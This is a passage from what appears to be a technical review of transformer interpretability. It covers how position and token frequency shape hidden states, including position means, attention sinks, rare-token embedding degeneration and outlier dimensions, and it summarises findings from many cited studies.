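Given this decomposition, one simple correction is to subtract pos(t) from every hidden state before studying the trajectory. In the worked example, text A then stays at (2, 1) and text B at (2, −1), so the apparent movement disappears but the difference between the texts remains.

Subtracting the context mean does the opposite. Both texts become (3, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0), so two unrelated texts follow the same path. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) follows hidden states through responses of up to 15,000 tokens and, in the same way, subtracts each response's average before measuring the shape of its path. This removes constant differences between prompts but leaves the position means untouched, so they make up a larger share of what remains.

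Which mean a study subtracts can change its findings. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how similar hidden states are at increasing distances within a text, in models including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Its centring removes any position embedding exactly at the input layer. With this centring alone, total similarity rose fairly steadily with depth, but when Cagnetta and Acevedo also subtracted each text's own mean, it roughly levelled off in the second half of the network.

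A researcher can estimate position means by running a set of reference texts through the model and averaging the hidden states at each position and layer. The reference set should exclude the text under study, which would otherwise contribute to its own correction. It should also be large, because even with no position effect, the position means of C unrelated texts account for about 1/C of the variance by chance, or 5% for 20 texts. Averaging neighbouring positions reduces this noise where the true means change smoothly, but the first few tokens need separate treatment because they differ sharply from the rest.

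The reference texts also need to resemble the texts under study. GPT-2's relative norm averages 0.84 over layers on web pages but about 0.66 on code, so position means computed on one may not suit the other. The texts should also be similar in length, because in several of the models that Dong and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the position means changed rapidly beyond that length.

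There is good evidence that adding and subtracting position means can work. Dong and colleagues took a TinyLlama model without positional encoding, whose perplexity exceeded 1,000 on texts of 4,096 tokens. At the fourth layer, they subtracted the position means from all but the first four tokens and added a stretched version of the curve the model had learned on shorter texts. Perplexity fell to 15.58, close to the model's normal 11.92 on texts of 2,048 tokens. For this to work, a sum of position and content must have been a fair approximation of the hidden states at that layer.

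Hidden states may have a smaller position component to subtract when a model uses RoPE. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) removed position vectors from hidden states and compared the damage with that from removing random vectors of the same length. When the model used only position embeddings, removing the position vectors did more damage than removing random ones. When it also used RoPE, the difference disappeared after layer 2.

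### Interactions and shared order

Position means capture only the average effect of position. If text B in the worked example were (1, −1), (2, −1), (3, −1), it would move right while text A moves left. The average would then be (2, 0) at every position, so all position means would be zero. Subtracting them would change nothing, even though each text moves steadily from token to token. All of that movement would be in the residual, which Song and Zhong call "not negligible" but did not study closely.

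Layer normalisation can create such interactions. Suppose a token vector of length 3 is at right angles to a position vector of length 4. Their sum has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 shrinks the token's part to 0.6. If the position vector had length 1 instead, the token's part would be about 0.95. The same token's part can therefore be over 50% larger at one position than at another, and subtracting an average can't undo that.

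*Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) shows why this may be a minor problem in much of GPT-2's input. After the first hundred positions, the position embeddings have nearly constant length, and their cosine with token embeddings is at most 0.15. The scaling is therefore almost the same at every later position. This argument applies to the input to the first layer, but deeper layers have more ways to combine position with content.

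Comparing hidden states only at the same position removes the need to subtract the effect of position, because differences between positions can't affect the result. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) calculates, separately at each position, how much of the variance in hidden states remains after accounting for the task and the current token. Little remains late in the context.

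Subtracting the position means can also remove content. Suppose texts A and B are both recipes that list the ingredients before the method, and the first coordinate records how much a passage is about ingredients. The six hidden states could be the same as in the original example. The decomposition would then assign the whole change to position, and subtraction would delete a real change of content. The same happens with essays that open with a question and end with a conclusion, or with solutions that set up an equation before solving it. The problem is extreme in chat prompts, because a fixed template puts the same tokens at the same positions every time.

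Reference texts without a shared order reduce the risk. Passages cut from random points in long documents have no common opening or ending, so their position means should contain much less content. A researcher can compare the position means of such passages with those of complete documents of the same kind and length. At positions where the two differ by more than sampling noise, subtracting the complete-document means would probably remove some of the documents' common structure along with position.

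## How left-to-right models build up position signals

With RoPE, or with no positional encoding (NoPE), a token's embedding doesn't depend on its position, so any position mean in later layers must come from the network itself. One source is the causal mask, which lets later tokens attend to more tokens than earlier ones can.

### Averaging over a growing past

Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can see, and consider a single coordinate of the values it averages. Treat those values as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance s². The head's output at token t is

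(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ) / t

The variances of independent numbers add, so the sum has variance t · s². Dividing the sum by t divides its variance by t², which leaves s²/t. If s² is 1, the output's variance is 1 at the first token, 0.25 at the fourth and 0.01 at the hundredth, and its typical size falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1. The output's size therefore roughly indicates how many tokens came before.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, proposed self-attention variance as a source of position information in models without positional encoding. They fed random vectors instead of words to an untrained GPT-style model with random weights, so that only the architecture could supply position. A small trained probe could still estimate where a token stood in a sequence of 512. Its average error was lower than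 the 128 positions expected from always guessing the middle, and it fell further as they added layers.

This cue survives layer normalisation, even though normalisation removes a vector's overall size. The residual connection adds the head's output to the token's own vector before normalisation, which then keeps the proportions of that mixture. With the settings that Chi and colleagues used, attention contributes 99.6% of the mixture's variance at the first token, 70% at the hundredth and 32% at the 512th.

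The cue is much weaker late in a text because the variance halves between tokens 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between tokens 500 and 501. Encoders such as BERT lack the cue because every token attends to all L tokens, so the variance is s²/L at every position. This is consistent with the very poor perplexity of masked models without position information. When Chi and colleagues checked a left-to-right model trained on real text, its lowest layer followed the formula closely, but its higher layers did not.

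Real values also tend to point in similar directions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) model them in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* as vectors of length 1 that share a common direction. If α is the cosine between each value and that direction, the squared length of the output under equal attention over t tokens averages α² + (1 − α²)/t. As t grows, the output's length therefore levels off instead of shrinking towards zero. In Llama 3.1 8B without its start marker, the length of the first layer's attention output was 0.87 at the first token, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th. Equal attention to independent values would have reduced it to about 0.11 by the 65th token.

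### Neighbours with a shared past

Nearby tokens average over nearly the same earlier tokens, so their outputs point in similar directions. If the weights are equal and the values are orthogonal to one another, the cosine between the outputs at positions i and j, with i < j, is √(i/j). It is 0.91 for tokens 5 and 6, and 0.5 for tokens 5 and 20.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, compared this similarity with variance as a cue to position. They trained six-layer models without positional encoding on short digit tasks, such as reversing a string of up to 16 digits. They scored how consistently each cue followed the order of the tokens, where 0.5 is chance.

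Before training, both cues scored at least 0.90 in every layer. After training on the reversal task, similarity scored 0.98 at the second layer and 0.83 at the last, while variance scored only 0.61 and 0.63. Variance alone therefore can't explain the position information in these models. Zuo and colleagues doubt that even both cues together fully explain it, because the models performed better than the cues would allow. Their inputs were also very short, at most 32 tokens in the probing tests.

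Similarity between neighbours also becomes less useful in long texts. By the same formula, two tokens ten places apart have a cosine of 0.71 at positions 10 and 20, but 0.995 at positions 1,000 and 1,010. Dawes and colleagues show that sliding-window attention, which limits each token to the last w tokens, avoids this problem. After the first window, the cosine at distance d is 1 − d/w at every position. With a window of 64, tokens ten places apart have a cosine of 0.84.

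Dawes and colleagues trained hybrid models that alternate such layers with NoPE layers that see the whole text. The similarity between neighbouring points increased during training. They cite Puvvada and colleagues (2025), whose probes recovered absolute position from models with only global NoPE attention but not from hybrids. Neighbouring points on a hybrid model's trajectory may therefore be similar even if probes can't recover absolute position from its hidden states.

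### From spread to position means

With equal attention weights, neither cue makes the mean depend on position. Over many texts, v₁ has the same average as (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/4, and only the spread around that average differs. Dong and colleagues prove this for the first layer. Subtracting position means would leave the variance cue in place, and removing it would also require dividing by the typical spread at each position.

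A head's average output differs by position once the head gives more weight to some tokens than others. Suppose each token's value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the head gives +1 three times the weight of −1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output averages 0 over many texts. At the second token, the output is 1 for two +1s, −1 for two −1s, and (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 for a mixed pair. Mixed pairs occur half the time, so the average is 0.25. It rises to 0.34 at the third token and approaches 0.5 at later positions.

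The average now depends on position and changes fastest over the first few tokens. Dong and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences with a head that has a similar preference and found the same early rise, both with and without RoPE.

### How position spreads from the first tokens

To study trained models, Dong and colleagues took TinyLlama, a RoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained six variants of it on a further 50 billion tokens, in texts of 2,048 tokens. In three variants, each token could attend to all earlier tokens. One of these used RoPE, one used ALiBi and one had no positional encoding. The other three variants limited attention to a sliding window. Two of these had no positional encoding, with windows of 512 and 80 tokens, and the third used RoPE with a 512-token window.

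As in the larger models, only the first few tokens (here about four) had clearly distinct average hidden states after the first layer. By layer 7, the differences had spread to the rest of the text.

In the window models, the position signal spreads further from the start of the text with each layer. Dong and colleagues compared each position's average with the average at a position too far along for the start to influence, and called the earlier position distinct if the cosine between the two was below 0.99. With a 512-token window, only the first few positions were distinct after layer 1, and each further layer added about 512. A token can draw only on the 512 tokens up to its own position, so differences that begin at the start of the text move forward by at most one window per layer. At that rate, they need about four layers after the first to cross a text of 2,048 tokens.

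Dong and colleagues then tested whether later positions depend on the first few. They removed parts of the values that tokens 1 to 4 pass on through attention, and measured perplexity and the average hidden states after token 256. The table gives the results for the two full-attention models. "Similarity" is the cosine between the average hidden states before and after the removal.

| Removed from tokens 1 to 4 | NoPE perplexity | NoPE similarity | RoPE perplexity | RoPE similarity |
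|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 | 1 |
| The whole value | over 1,000 | −0.16 | 11.98 | 0.84 |
| Overall mean and position means | over 1,000 | −0.18 | 12.28 | 0.85 |
| Position means only | over 1,000 | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.17 |
| The part specific to each text | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 | 1.00 |

The part that varies from text to text hardly matters, so later tokens mainly use what the first four tokens have in common across texts. Removing the whole value from tokens 4 to 256 does far less damage, raising perplexity to only 8.97 in the NoPE model and 6.44 in the RoPE model.

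The NoPE model collapses without the first four tokens' values, while the RoPE model's perplexity only doubles. This makes sense because RoPE still supplies the distances between tokens. The averages behind the 0.84 similarity include the overall mean, which is the same at every position and could account for much of that similarity. The 0.84 therefore doesn't show that the RoPE model's position means were preserved.

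Both models also started as the same RoPE model, so the NoPE variant had to adapt to losing its position encoding. Dong and colleagues therefore trained another NoPE model from scratch. Removing the first tokens' values still raised its perplexity sharply, from 11.03 to 225. Removing the values of tokens 32 to 256 doubled its perplexity to 22, so this model also depended more on later tokens.

### Position signals past the training window

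The six variants were trained on positions up to 2,048. When Dong and colleagues ran them on texts of 8,192 tokens, only the NoPE model with an 80-token window and the RoPE model with a 512-token window kept a stable perplexity. Past token 2,048, the average hidden states of these two models stayed close to those they had produced within the training length, while the averages of the other four moved away from any they had produced before.

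Window size may explain why one NoPE window model succeeded and the other failed. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so with an 80-token window the first token can influence positions at most 1,760 tokens ahead. All later positions have the same average, including those past the 2,048-token training length. With a 512-token window, the first token can influence positions more than 11,000 tokens ahead, so the averages can keep changing past the training length. The 512-token-window model's perplexity on books rose from 12.86 at 2,048 tokens to 714 at 4,096.

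Full-sized models also fail past their context window. Llama 3 8B has a window of 8,192 tokens, and its perplexity rose from 6.74 to more than 1,000 at twice that length. The attention on its first tokens fell from 0.467 within the window to 0.005 in the last quarter of the longer text. RoPE's rotation angles also exceed their training range at this length, so the shift in position means may be a symptom of the failure. The NoPE variants of TinyLlama have no such angles, so they are stronger evidence that unfamiliar position means cause part of the failure.

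Methods for extending the context window stretch the position means. Dynamic NTK, for example, slows RoPE's rotations when a text is longer than the context window. On texts of 4,096 tokens, it kept the RoPE variant's perplexity at 6.00 and stretched its position means by a factor of about 2.05. The average hidden state at token 4,000 then resembles the one found near token 2,000 without the extension. Anyone subtracting position means from such a model should estimate them with the same extension method turned on.

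In the NoPE model, Dong and colleagues got a similar stretch by multiplying attention scores by 1.2. Scaling all the scores stretched the position means by a factor of 2.56, and scaling only those for the first few tokens stretched them by 2.38, so most of the effect came from those tokens.

### The oversized first hidden state

The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends on that token alone. Llama models normally open each text with the same start marker, and Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that the marker's hidden state is identical across prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the length of this hidden state grows from 1.13 in the embedding to 594 within six layers, then stays near that value for most of the network. The hidden states of later tokens are typically about one-fourteenth as long at the same layer.

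This token is usually an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token holds useful information. In that case, the head does little harm if most of its weight goes to a token whose value vector adds almost nothing to the output.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the attention sink in Llama 2 7B to averaging. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output isn't averaged with anything and keeps its full variance. A single unit in an early feed-forward network responds strongly to this output and hardly at all to those of later tokens. The unit writes mainly to a few coordinates, and after normalisation one of these is 263 times the average size. The first token's key then points in nearly the same direction in every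 text, and many heads produce queries that match it.

To test this account, Li and colleagues stopped the eleventh token from attending to earlier ones, and it became a new sink. Increasing the difference between its attention output and the average value also made it a sink, but lengthening the output vector alone did not. This is strong evidence that the missing averaging causes the sink, whatever its position.

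The role of the start marker is less clear. When Peng and colleagues removed it from three Llama models, the sink returned to nearly full strength by the third layer, but in Mistral 7B the share of heads with a strong sink fell from 87% to 2%. Ruscio and colleagues found that replacing the marker with an uncommon token suppressed the sink in Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in which Peng and colleagues saw it return. Ning and colleagues fed every vocabulary token to the original LLaMA 7B as the first token, and the vast majority developed very long hidden states. This supports position, rather than the marker itself, as the cause, at least in that model.

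Sinks may also explain the odd ablation result for the RoPE model, where removing only the position means did more damage than removing the whole value. As with Llama 3, the cause may be the overall mean, which was left in place. Later tokens attend so heavily to the first few tokens that they would receive a large amount of this mean, whereas the values at a sink normally add little.

One such hidden state can dominate a plot. Suppose 99 hidden states of length 1 scatter around zero in many directions, and one of length 14 lies at right angles to them all. After centring, the long state's direction accounts for 194 of the total 293 in squared length. The first principal component therefore captures about 66% of the variance, although it separates just one token from the rest. On the plot, the other 99 would form a tight clump at one end. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*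 (2025) found that the start marker's extreme values also make a text's hidden states appear to occupy far fewer dimensions in the middle layers.

The first token's hidden state is unusually long, so Ning and colleagues often leave it out of their plots or scale all hidden states to length 1. Scaling removes the extra length but not the unusual direction. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), this direction is almost the same for every input once the state has grown. Leaving out the first token may not be enough if the text contains a long run of one repeated token. Li and colleagues expect such a run to trigger the same growth, because averaging identical values doesn't shrink them.

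### RoPE's own contribution

RoPE helps a model learn. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) trained models with and without it on 16 billion tokens, and the RoPE model did better throughout. Position information can develop without RoPE, but more slowly. It is much harder to determine how much RoPE adds to the position means in hidden states, because every left-to-right model with RoPE also has a causal mask.

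*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that RoPE can make attention fall slightly with distance within a layer. Over several layers, the causal mask counteracts this by increasing the influence of early tokens.

Ruscio and colleagues tried to separate the effects of RoPE and the causal mask in trained models. Switching off RoPE's rotations made attention scores depend on absolute position two to three times as much, so RoPE seems to hide some of the position information already in the hidden states. Removing the causal mask instead left 35% of the dependence on absolute position in Llama 3.2 3B, 12% in Mistral 7B and 9% in Qwen 2.5 3B.

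They attribute the lost part to softmax, which divides by a sum that has more terms for later tokens. But they measured the scores before softmax, so this sum can affect scores only in later layers, through the hidden states passed on to them. Removing the mask also changes those hidden states in other ways. Both tests also ran the models under conditions that were absent from training, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how much each component contributes in normal use.

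The comparison between TinyLlama variants has a different limitation, because even the NoPE version started from weights trained with RoPE. A cleaner test would be to train two models from scratch that differ only in whether they use RoPE, and compare their position means at every layer. The model without RoPE would probably have higher perplexity, so the test should also compare checkpoints where the two models have similar perplexity.

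## How word frequency separates hidden states

Neighbouring tokens have nearly the same position, but one can be thousands of times as common as the other. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) counted the tokens in English Wikipedia using four models' tokenizers. The ten most common tokens made up about a quarter of the text, and the next 90 made up another 16–20%, so most tokens in a vocabulary are rare.

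The frequencies of both the current token and the next one can affect a hidden state, because the state begins as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next. In "the lentils and the spoon", the first "the" is a common token followed by an uncommon one, while "lentils" is uncommon and followed by the very common "and". The two frequencies can therefore change in opposite directions from one token to the next, and a study of only one may miss the effect of the other.

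### How training pushes rare tokens away

A model scores each candidate for the next token with a dot product, lᵢ = eᵢ · h, where h is the final hidden state and eᵢ is the output embedding of token i. Softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities pᵢ. It follows from the gradient in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) that one step of plain gradient descent changes eᵢ by

η · (δᵢ − pᵢ) · h

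Here η is the step size, and δᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The correct token's embedding moves towards the hidden state, and every other embedding moves away from it in proportion to the probability the model gave its token.

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 0.00002. The pulls on a token's embedding therefore outweigh the pushes by about 2,000 to 1 if the token makes up 4% of the text, but the pushes outweigh the pulls by 20 to 1 if it occurs once in a million tokens. The pushes on a rare token come from many different contexts, so their differences largely cancel and the embedding moves away from the average hidden state. Other rare tokens get almost the same pushes, so their embeddings move in the same direction.

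The push weakens once the model's probability for a token has fallen to the token's actual frequency, but the gap between the logits of common and rare tokens has to remain. In an average context, a token with a frequency of 4% should be about 40,000 times as likely as a one-in-a-million token, so their logits must differ by ln 40,000, or about 10.6. Unless the model has a separate bias for each token, that difference must come from the dot products with the hidden state.

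In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) analysed the extreme case of a word that never occurs in the training data, so that training only pushes its embedding away from hidden states. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling however far the embedding moves in that direction. For the hidden states (1, 2), (2, −1) and (3, 0), the direction (−1, 0) works, but it would stop working if (−1, 0) were also a hidden state. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation makes this very likely. They also show that a rare word's embedding behaves almost like an unseen word's, and that the embeddings of two rare words end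 up close together because nearly all sentences contain neither word.

*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested the mechanism by intervening in training. The researchers trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia text and labelled 20% of the vocabulary as rare. The rare embeddings bunched together first, and the others followed. When the researchers froze the rare embeddings at their starting values, the embeddings spread more evenly in all directions. A score for this evenness (1 is perfectly even) rose from 0.29 to 0.74, and from 0.43 to 0.84 among frequent tokens. Overall perplexity stayed at 20.8, but perplexity on the rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018.

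They then split the gradient for a rare token into three parts:

- a pull towards contexts where that token comes next
- a push from contexts where a token outside the rare group comes next
- a push from contexts where a different rare token comes next

Most of the damage came from contexts where the next token is outside the rare group. The push from these contexts made perplexity on rare tokens almost ten times as high. The paper's training method weakens this push for tokens that have rarely appeared in recent training. In a separate comparison, the method raised the evenness score from 0.38 to 0.81 and cut rare-token perplexity from 439 to 75, while total perplexity stayed at 15.51. This is far better causal evidence than the RoBERTa retraining test for position embeddings, because the two models here predict equally well overall.

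The push acts on output embeddings. It directly changes input embeddings only in models that use one table for both, as BERT does. Six of the eight models studied in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) have separate tables. In those models, the prediction error changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in a text, so a rare token's embedding gets few updates. Weight decay, which shrinks weights throughout training, also affects rare tokens disproportionately, according to work reviewed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The input embeddings of rare and common tokens can therefore differ in these models too, but for reasons other than the push.

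### Measured differences between rare and common words

*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured BERT's embedding table by frequency rank. The last column below divides the distance to the three nearest neighbours by the average embedding length.

| Frequency rank | Average length | Average distance to 3 nearest neighbours | Distance ÷ length |
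|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.90 |

The rarest embeddings are about 50% longer than the most common ones and lie further from their neighbours. Much of the extra distance comes from their length. Gao and colleagues found that rare embeddings can share a general direction, but these embeddings can still lie far apart because the distance between two vectors at a given angle grows with their length.

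BERT normalises the sum of the token, position and segment vectors before the first layer, so differences in token vector length aren't directly preserved. But a longer token vector still makes up more of the sum. Rare tokens have longer vectors, so their hidden states should contain relatively less position information when they enter the network.

Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, studied BERT's hidden states, averaged over the last four layers. They trained classifiers to identify a word from one of its hidden states, with 1,000 words to choose from and a single training example of each. The classifiers were wrong 40% of the time for words with over 10 million occurrences in the training data, but only 3% of the time for words with 100 to 1,000. For each of 500 words, they also found the smallest sphere that contains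 ten of the word's hidden states. The radius tended to be larger for more frequent words, with a correlation of 0.63 between radius and log frequency.

Common words have close neighbours in the embedding table, but their hidden states vary more with context. These findings are compatible because the table compares different words with one another, while the spheres compare one word with itself in different sentences.

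Common words occur in more varied contexts and have more meanings, which may partly explain why their hidden states are more spread out. Zhou and colleagues controlled for context by putting different country names into the same sentences. The spheres enclosing the hidden states of African, Oceanian, Central American and Caribbean names were still 10–15% smaller than those for North American names, which tend to be more common in BERT's training data. In another test, a classifier identified which of 30 sentences a word's hidden state came from. Its error rate was 4.5% for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences and under 0.07% for words with more than 100,000. Hidden states of common words therefore seem to carry more information about the surrounding text.

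Sphere size affects how well cosine similarity predicts human judgements of similarity. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of words that people had rated for similarity in context, from 0 to 10, and fitted a line to predict the ratings from cosine similarity. The predictions tended to be too low for words with large spheres and too high for words with small ones. The line predicted 0.76 for "eliminate" and "out", which people rated 4.4, and 5.8 for "alcohol" and "chemistry", which people rated 3.6. Among the pairs that people rated most similar, the error's correlation with sphere size reached 0.42. Its correlation with frequency was 0.10 to 0.20, so frequency alone explains at most about 4% of the variance in these errors.

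### The frequency of the next token

A well-trained model's logits include log frequency. Li and colleagues write the logit for token x in context c as approximately

h · eₓ ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + a constant for the context

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of how many times more likely the context makes a token. If a token makes up 0.1% of all text and the context makes it 20 times more likely, its probability is 2%, and log 0.02 = log 20 + log 0.001. The first term is the PMI and the second is log p(x), the log of the token's overall frequency. The model can produce the log p(x) term using a component that is the same in every hidden state, as long as the output embeddings vary in that component's direction according to token frequency.

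In BERT and GPT-2, much of this component comes from β, the constant that the last layer normalisation adds to every hidden state. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed β, and the models predicted common words less often. In GPT-2 small, the gap between average predictions and actual word frequencies (a KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match) grew from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, it grew only to 0.17.

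BERT-base's hidden states are nearly orthogonal to β before the model adds it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Hidden states saved before this step contain much less of this frequency component than those saved after it. β is the same for every token, so it can't make a trajectory drift.

Several newer models have no β in the final normalisation. Macocco and colleagues studied eight models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that lack it, and looked instead for outlier dimensions in the last layer. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and had it predict the next token. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its typical absolute value was in the top 1% of all values in the layer.

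| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Without outliers | With outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
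| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions make common tokens more likely to be predicted. Without them, Pythia predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only the outliers left, it predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

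The outlier dimensions affect the logits through the output matrix. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies the hidden state's value in each dimension by the token's value in the matrix, then adds up the products. Common tokens tend to have matrix values that make the outliers' products large and positive. In Pythia, the 36 outliers together add about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150 compared with a token to which they add nothing.

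Macocco and colleagues examined whether the outlier dimensions lower the score of "the" in contexts where it doesn't fit, or still raise it and are outweighed by the other dimensions. In passages where Pythia predicted "States", the outliers still added about 5 to the score of "the" and only a little to that of "States", but the other 5,084 dimensions raised "States" by more than enough to make up the difference.

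They argue that the outliers implement a useful prediction rule, which is to guess a common token unless the context favors another. "The" and "a" alone are the right answer in 7.5% of the passages, so the rule is a simple starting point. The changes during training also fit this account. At step 500, Pythia had almost no outliers but already overpredicted words such as "the" and "and". Many outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them became damaging later in training, when the model's predictions were also more varied.

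The rule doesn't hold for every model. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the logits nearly cancel out, and removing them has little effect. These are also the only two of the eight models that use the same embedding table for input and output, but two cases are too few to show that this is the reason. StableLM does depend on its outliers, but they don't clearly favour any token.

Most of these outliers appear only in the last layer, so a trajectory through a middle layer would largely avoid them. In the last layer they are almost constant, but some of their values correlate with the frequency of the predicted token, and centring would not remove that variation.

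*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a related component that changes from token to token. It finds a direction in the output matrix that represents overall token frequencies. The further a final hidden state extends along this direction, the closer the model's prediction is to those frequencies. The direction involves many coordinates, and no single one accounts for it. This is compatible with Macocco and colleagues' result, because a direction can give a few dozen coordinates large weights and still involve thousands of others. A trajectory would move along the paper's direction whenever the model relied more on these frequencies and less on context.

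The average hidden state can also favor common tokens by default. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) passed a small model's average hidden state through its output matrix and got commas, "and", "the" and "in" as the top predictions. The model's average embedding had a cosine similarity of −0.62 with that state. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so we would expect a negative cosine if training pushes rare tokens' embeddings away from the average hidden state.

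### What causes BERT's outliers?

Luo and colleagues attributed BERT's outliers to position embeddings, and Kovaleva and colleagues found them in the constants of layer normalisation, but Puccetti and colleagues linked them to token frequency. They ran Wikipedia text through BERT-base and correlated the size of each outlier with how often the token occurs in the training data. The correlations were much higher for dimensions 308 and 381 than for random dimensions.

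Dimension 381 correlates most strongly with word frequency in layers 4 to 6, where switching it off also does the most damage. Dimension 308 correlates strongly with frequency in the early layers, but switching it off harms the prediction of masked words most in layers 10 and 11. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 behaves like 381 and dimension 77 like 308.

Puccetti and colleagues take this to suggest that both position and frequency may play a role, since position embeddings should matter most in early layers. But dimension 308 varies with frequency in early layers too, so depth alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Position and frequency also overlap in BERT's special tokens, which are very common and appear at the start and end of the input. The overall pattern remained when they left these tokens out, but full stops are also common and tend to come at the ends of sentences. A more direct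 test would predict each outlier's value from log frequency and position together, and measure how much each adds to the prediction.

To test for a causal effect, the team trained three medium-sized BERT models from the same starting weights. They trained the first on normal text with a separator marker after every sentence, and the second on text with about a tenth as many separators. For the third, they replaced many common tokens with random rare ones, which made the frequencies less skewed. They then measured each model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with and without the most damaging outlier.

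| Training text | Full model | Without the worst outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Fewer separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Fewer common tokens | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The model with less skewed frequencies hardly depends on its outliers, even though it has position embeddings like the others. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that it is also a worse model, which may explain part of the result. Still, the difference of about three points is much less of a problem than the collapse of RoBERTa without position embeddings. The results for the separators are harder to explain. If their high frequency made the outlier important, having fewer of them should have reduced the damage, but the damage rose from 13 points to 32. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one.

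Word frequency can't fully explain the outliers either, because the same team also found them in a Vision Transformer, which processes patches of images and has no vocabulary. Switching off two of its dimensions cut accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

Other experiments suggest that the optimiser contributes to outliers. *From Attention to Activation* replaced GPT-2's separate normalisation constants for each dimension with a single one for the whole vector, and outliers persisted. They also appeared with RMSProp, another optimiser that adapts each weight's step size. *S2D* (2026) cites a finding that outliers disappear, with no loss of performance, when training rotates the basis that Adam works in. But Adam doesn't make them inevitable, because *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports much smaller activations in models that use Adam and standard normalisation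 with a modified architecture.

These accounts can all be true because they concern different aspects of an outlier. Adam may explain why an extreme value appears in a single coordinate, and the normalisation constants can keep it large from layer to layer. Skewed frequencies may lead the model to use such a coordinate, and frequency and position could both affect how its value varies between tokens. For BERT, the evidence that the values vary with frequency is more direct than the evidence that they vary with position.

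### Evidence from multilingual models

In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found no major outliers in the last layer of multilingual BERT. They concluded that position embeddings can't be responsible for outliers, since multilingual BERT has position embeddings too. But this result shows only that position embeddings aren't enough to cause outliers on their own. By the same argument, skewed word frequencies aren't enough either, since the ordinary text that multilingual BERT was trained on also has them.

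Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, did find outliers in multilingual BERT. They used the case-sensitive version and averaged the hidden states over each sentence, which makes small outliers easier to detect. Their results also varied by layer. At layer 8, a single dimension accounted for 0.39 of an average cosine of 0.73. In the last layer, which Rajaee and Pilehvar examined, the largest outlier accounted for only 0.03 of 0.61. In both studies, no single dimension dominates the last layer.

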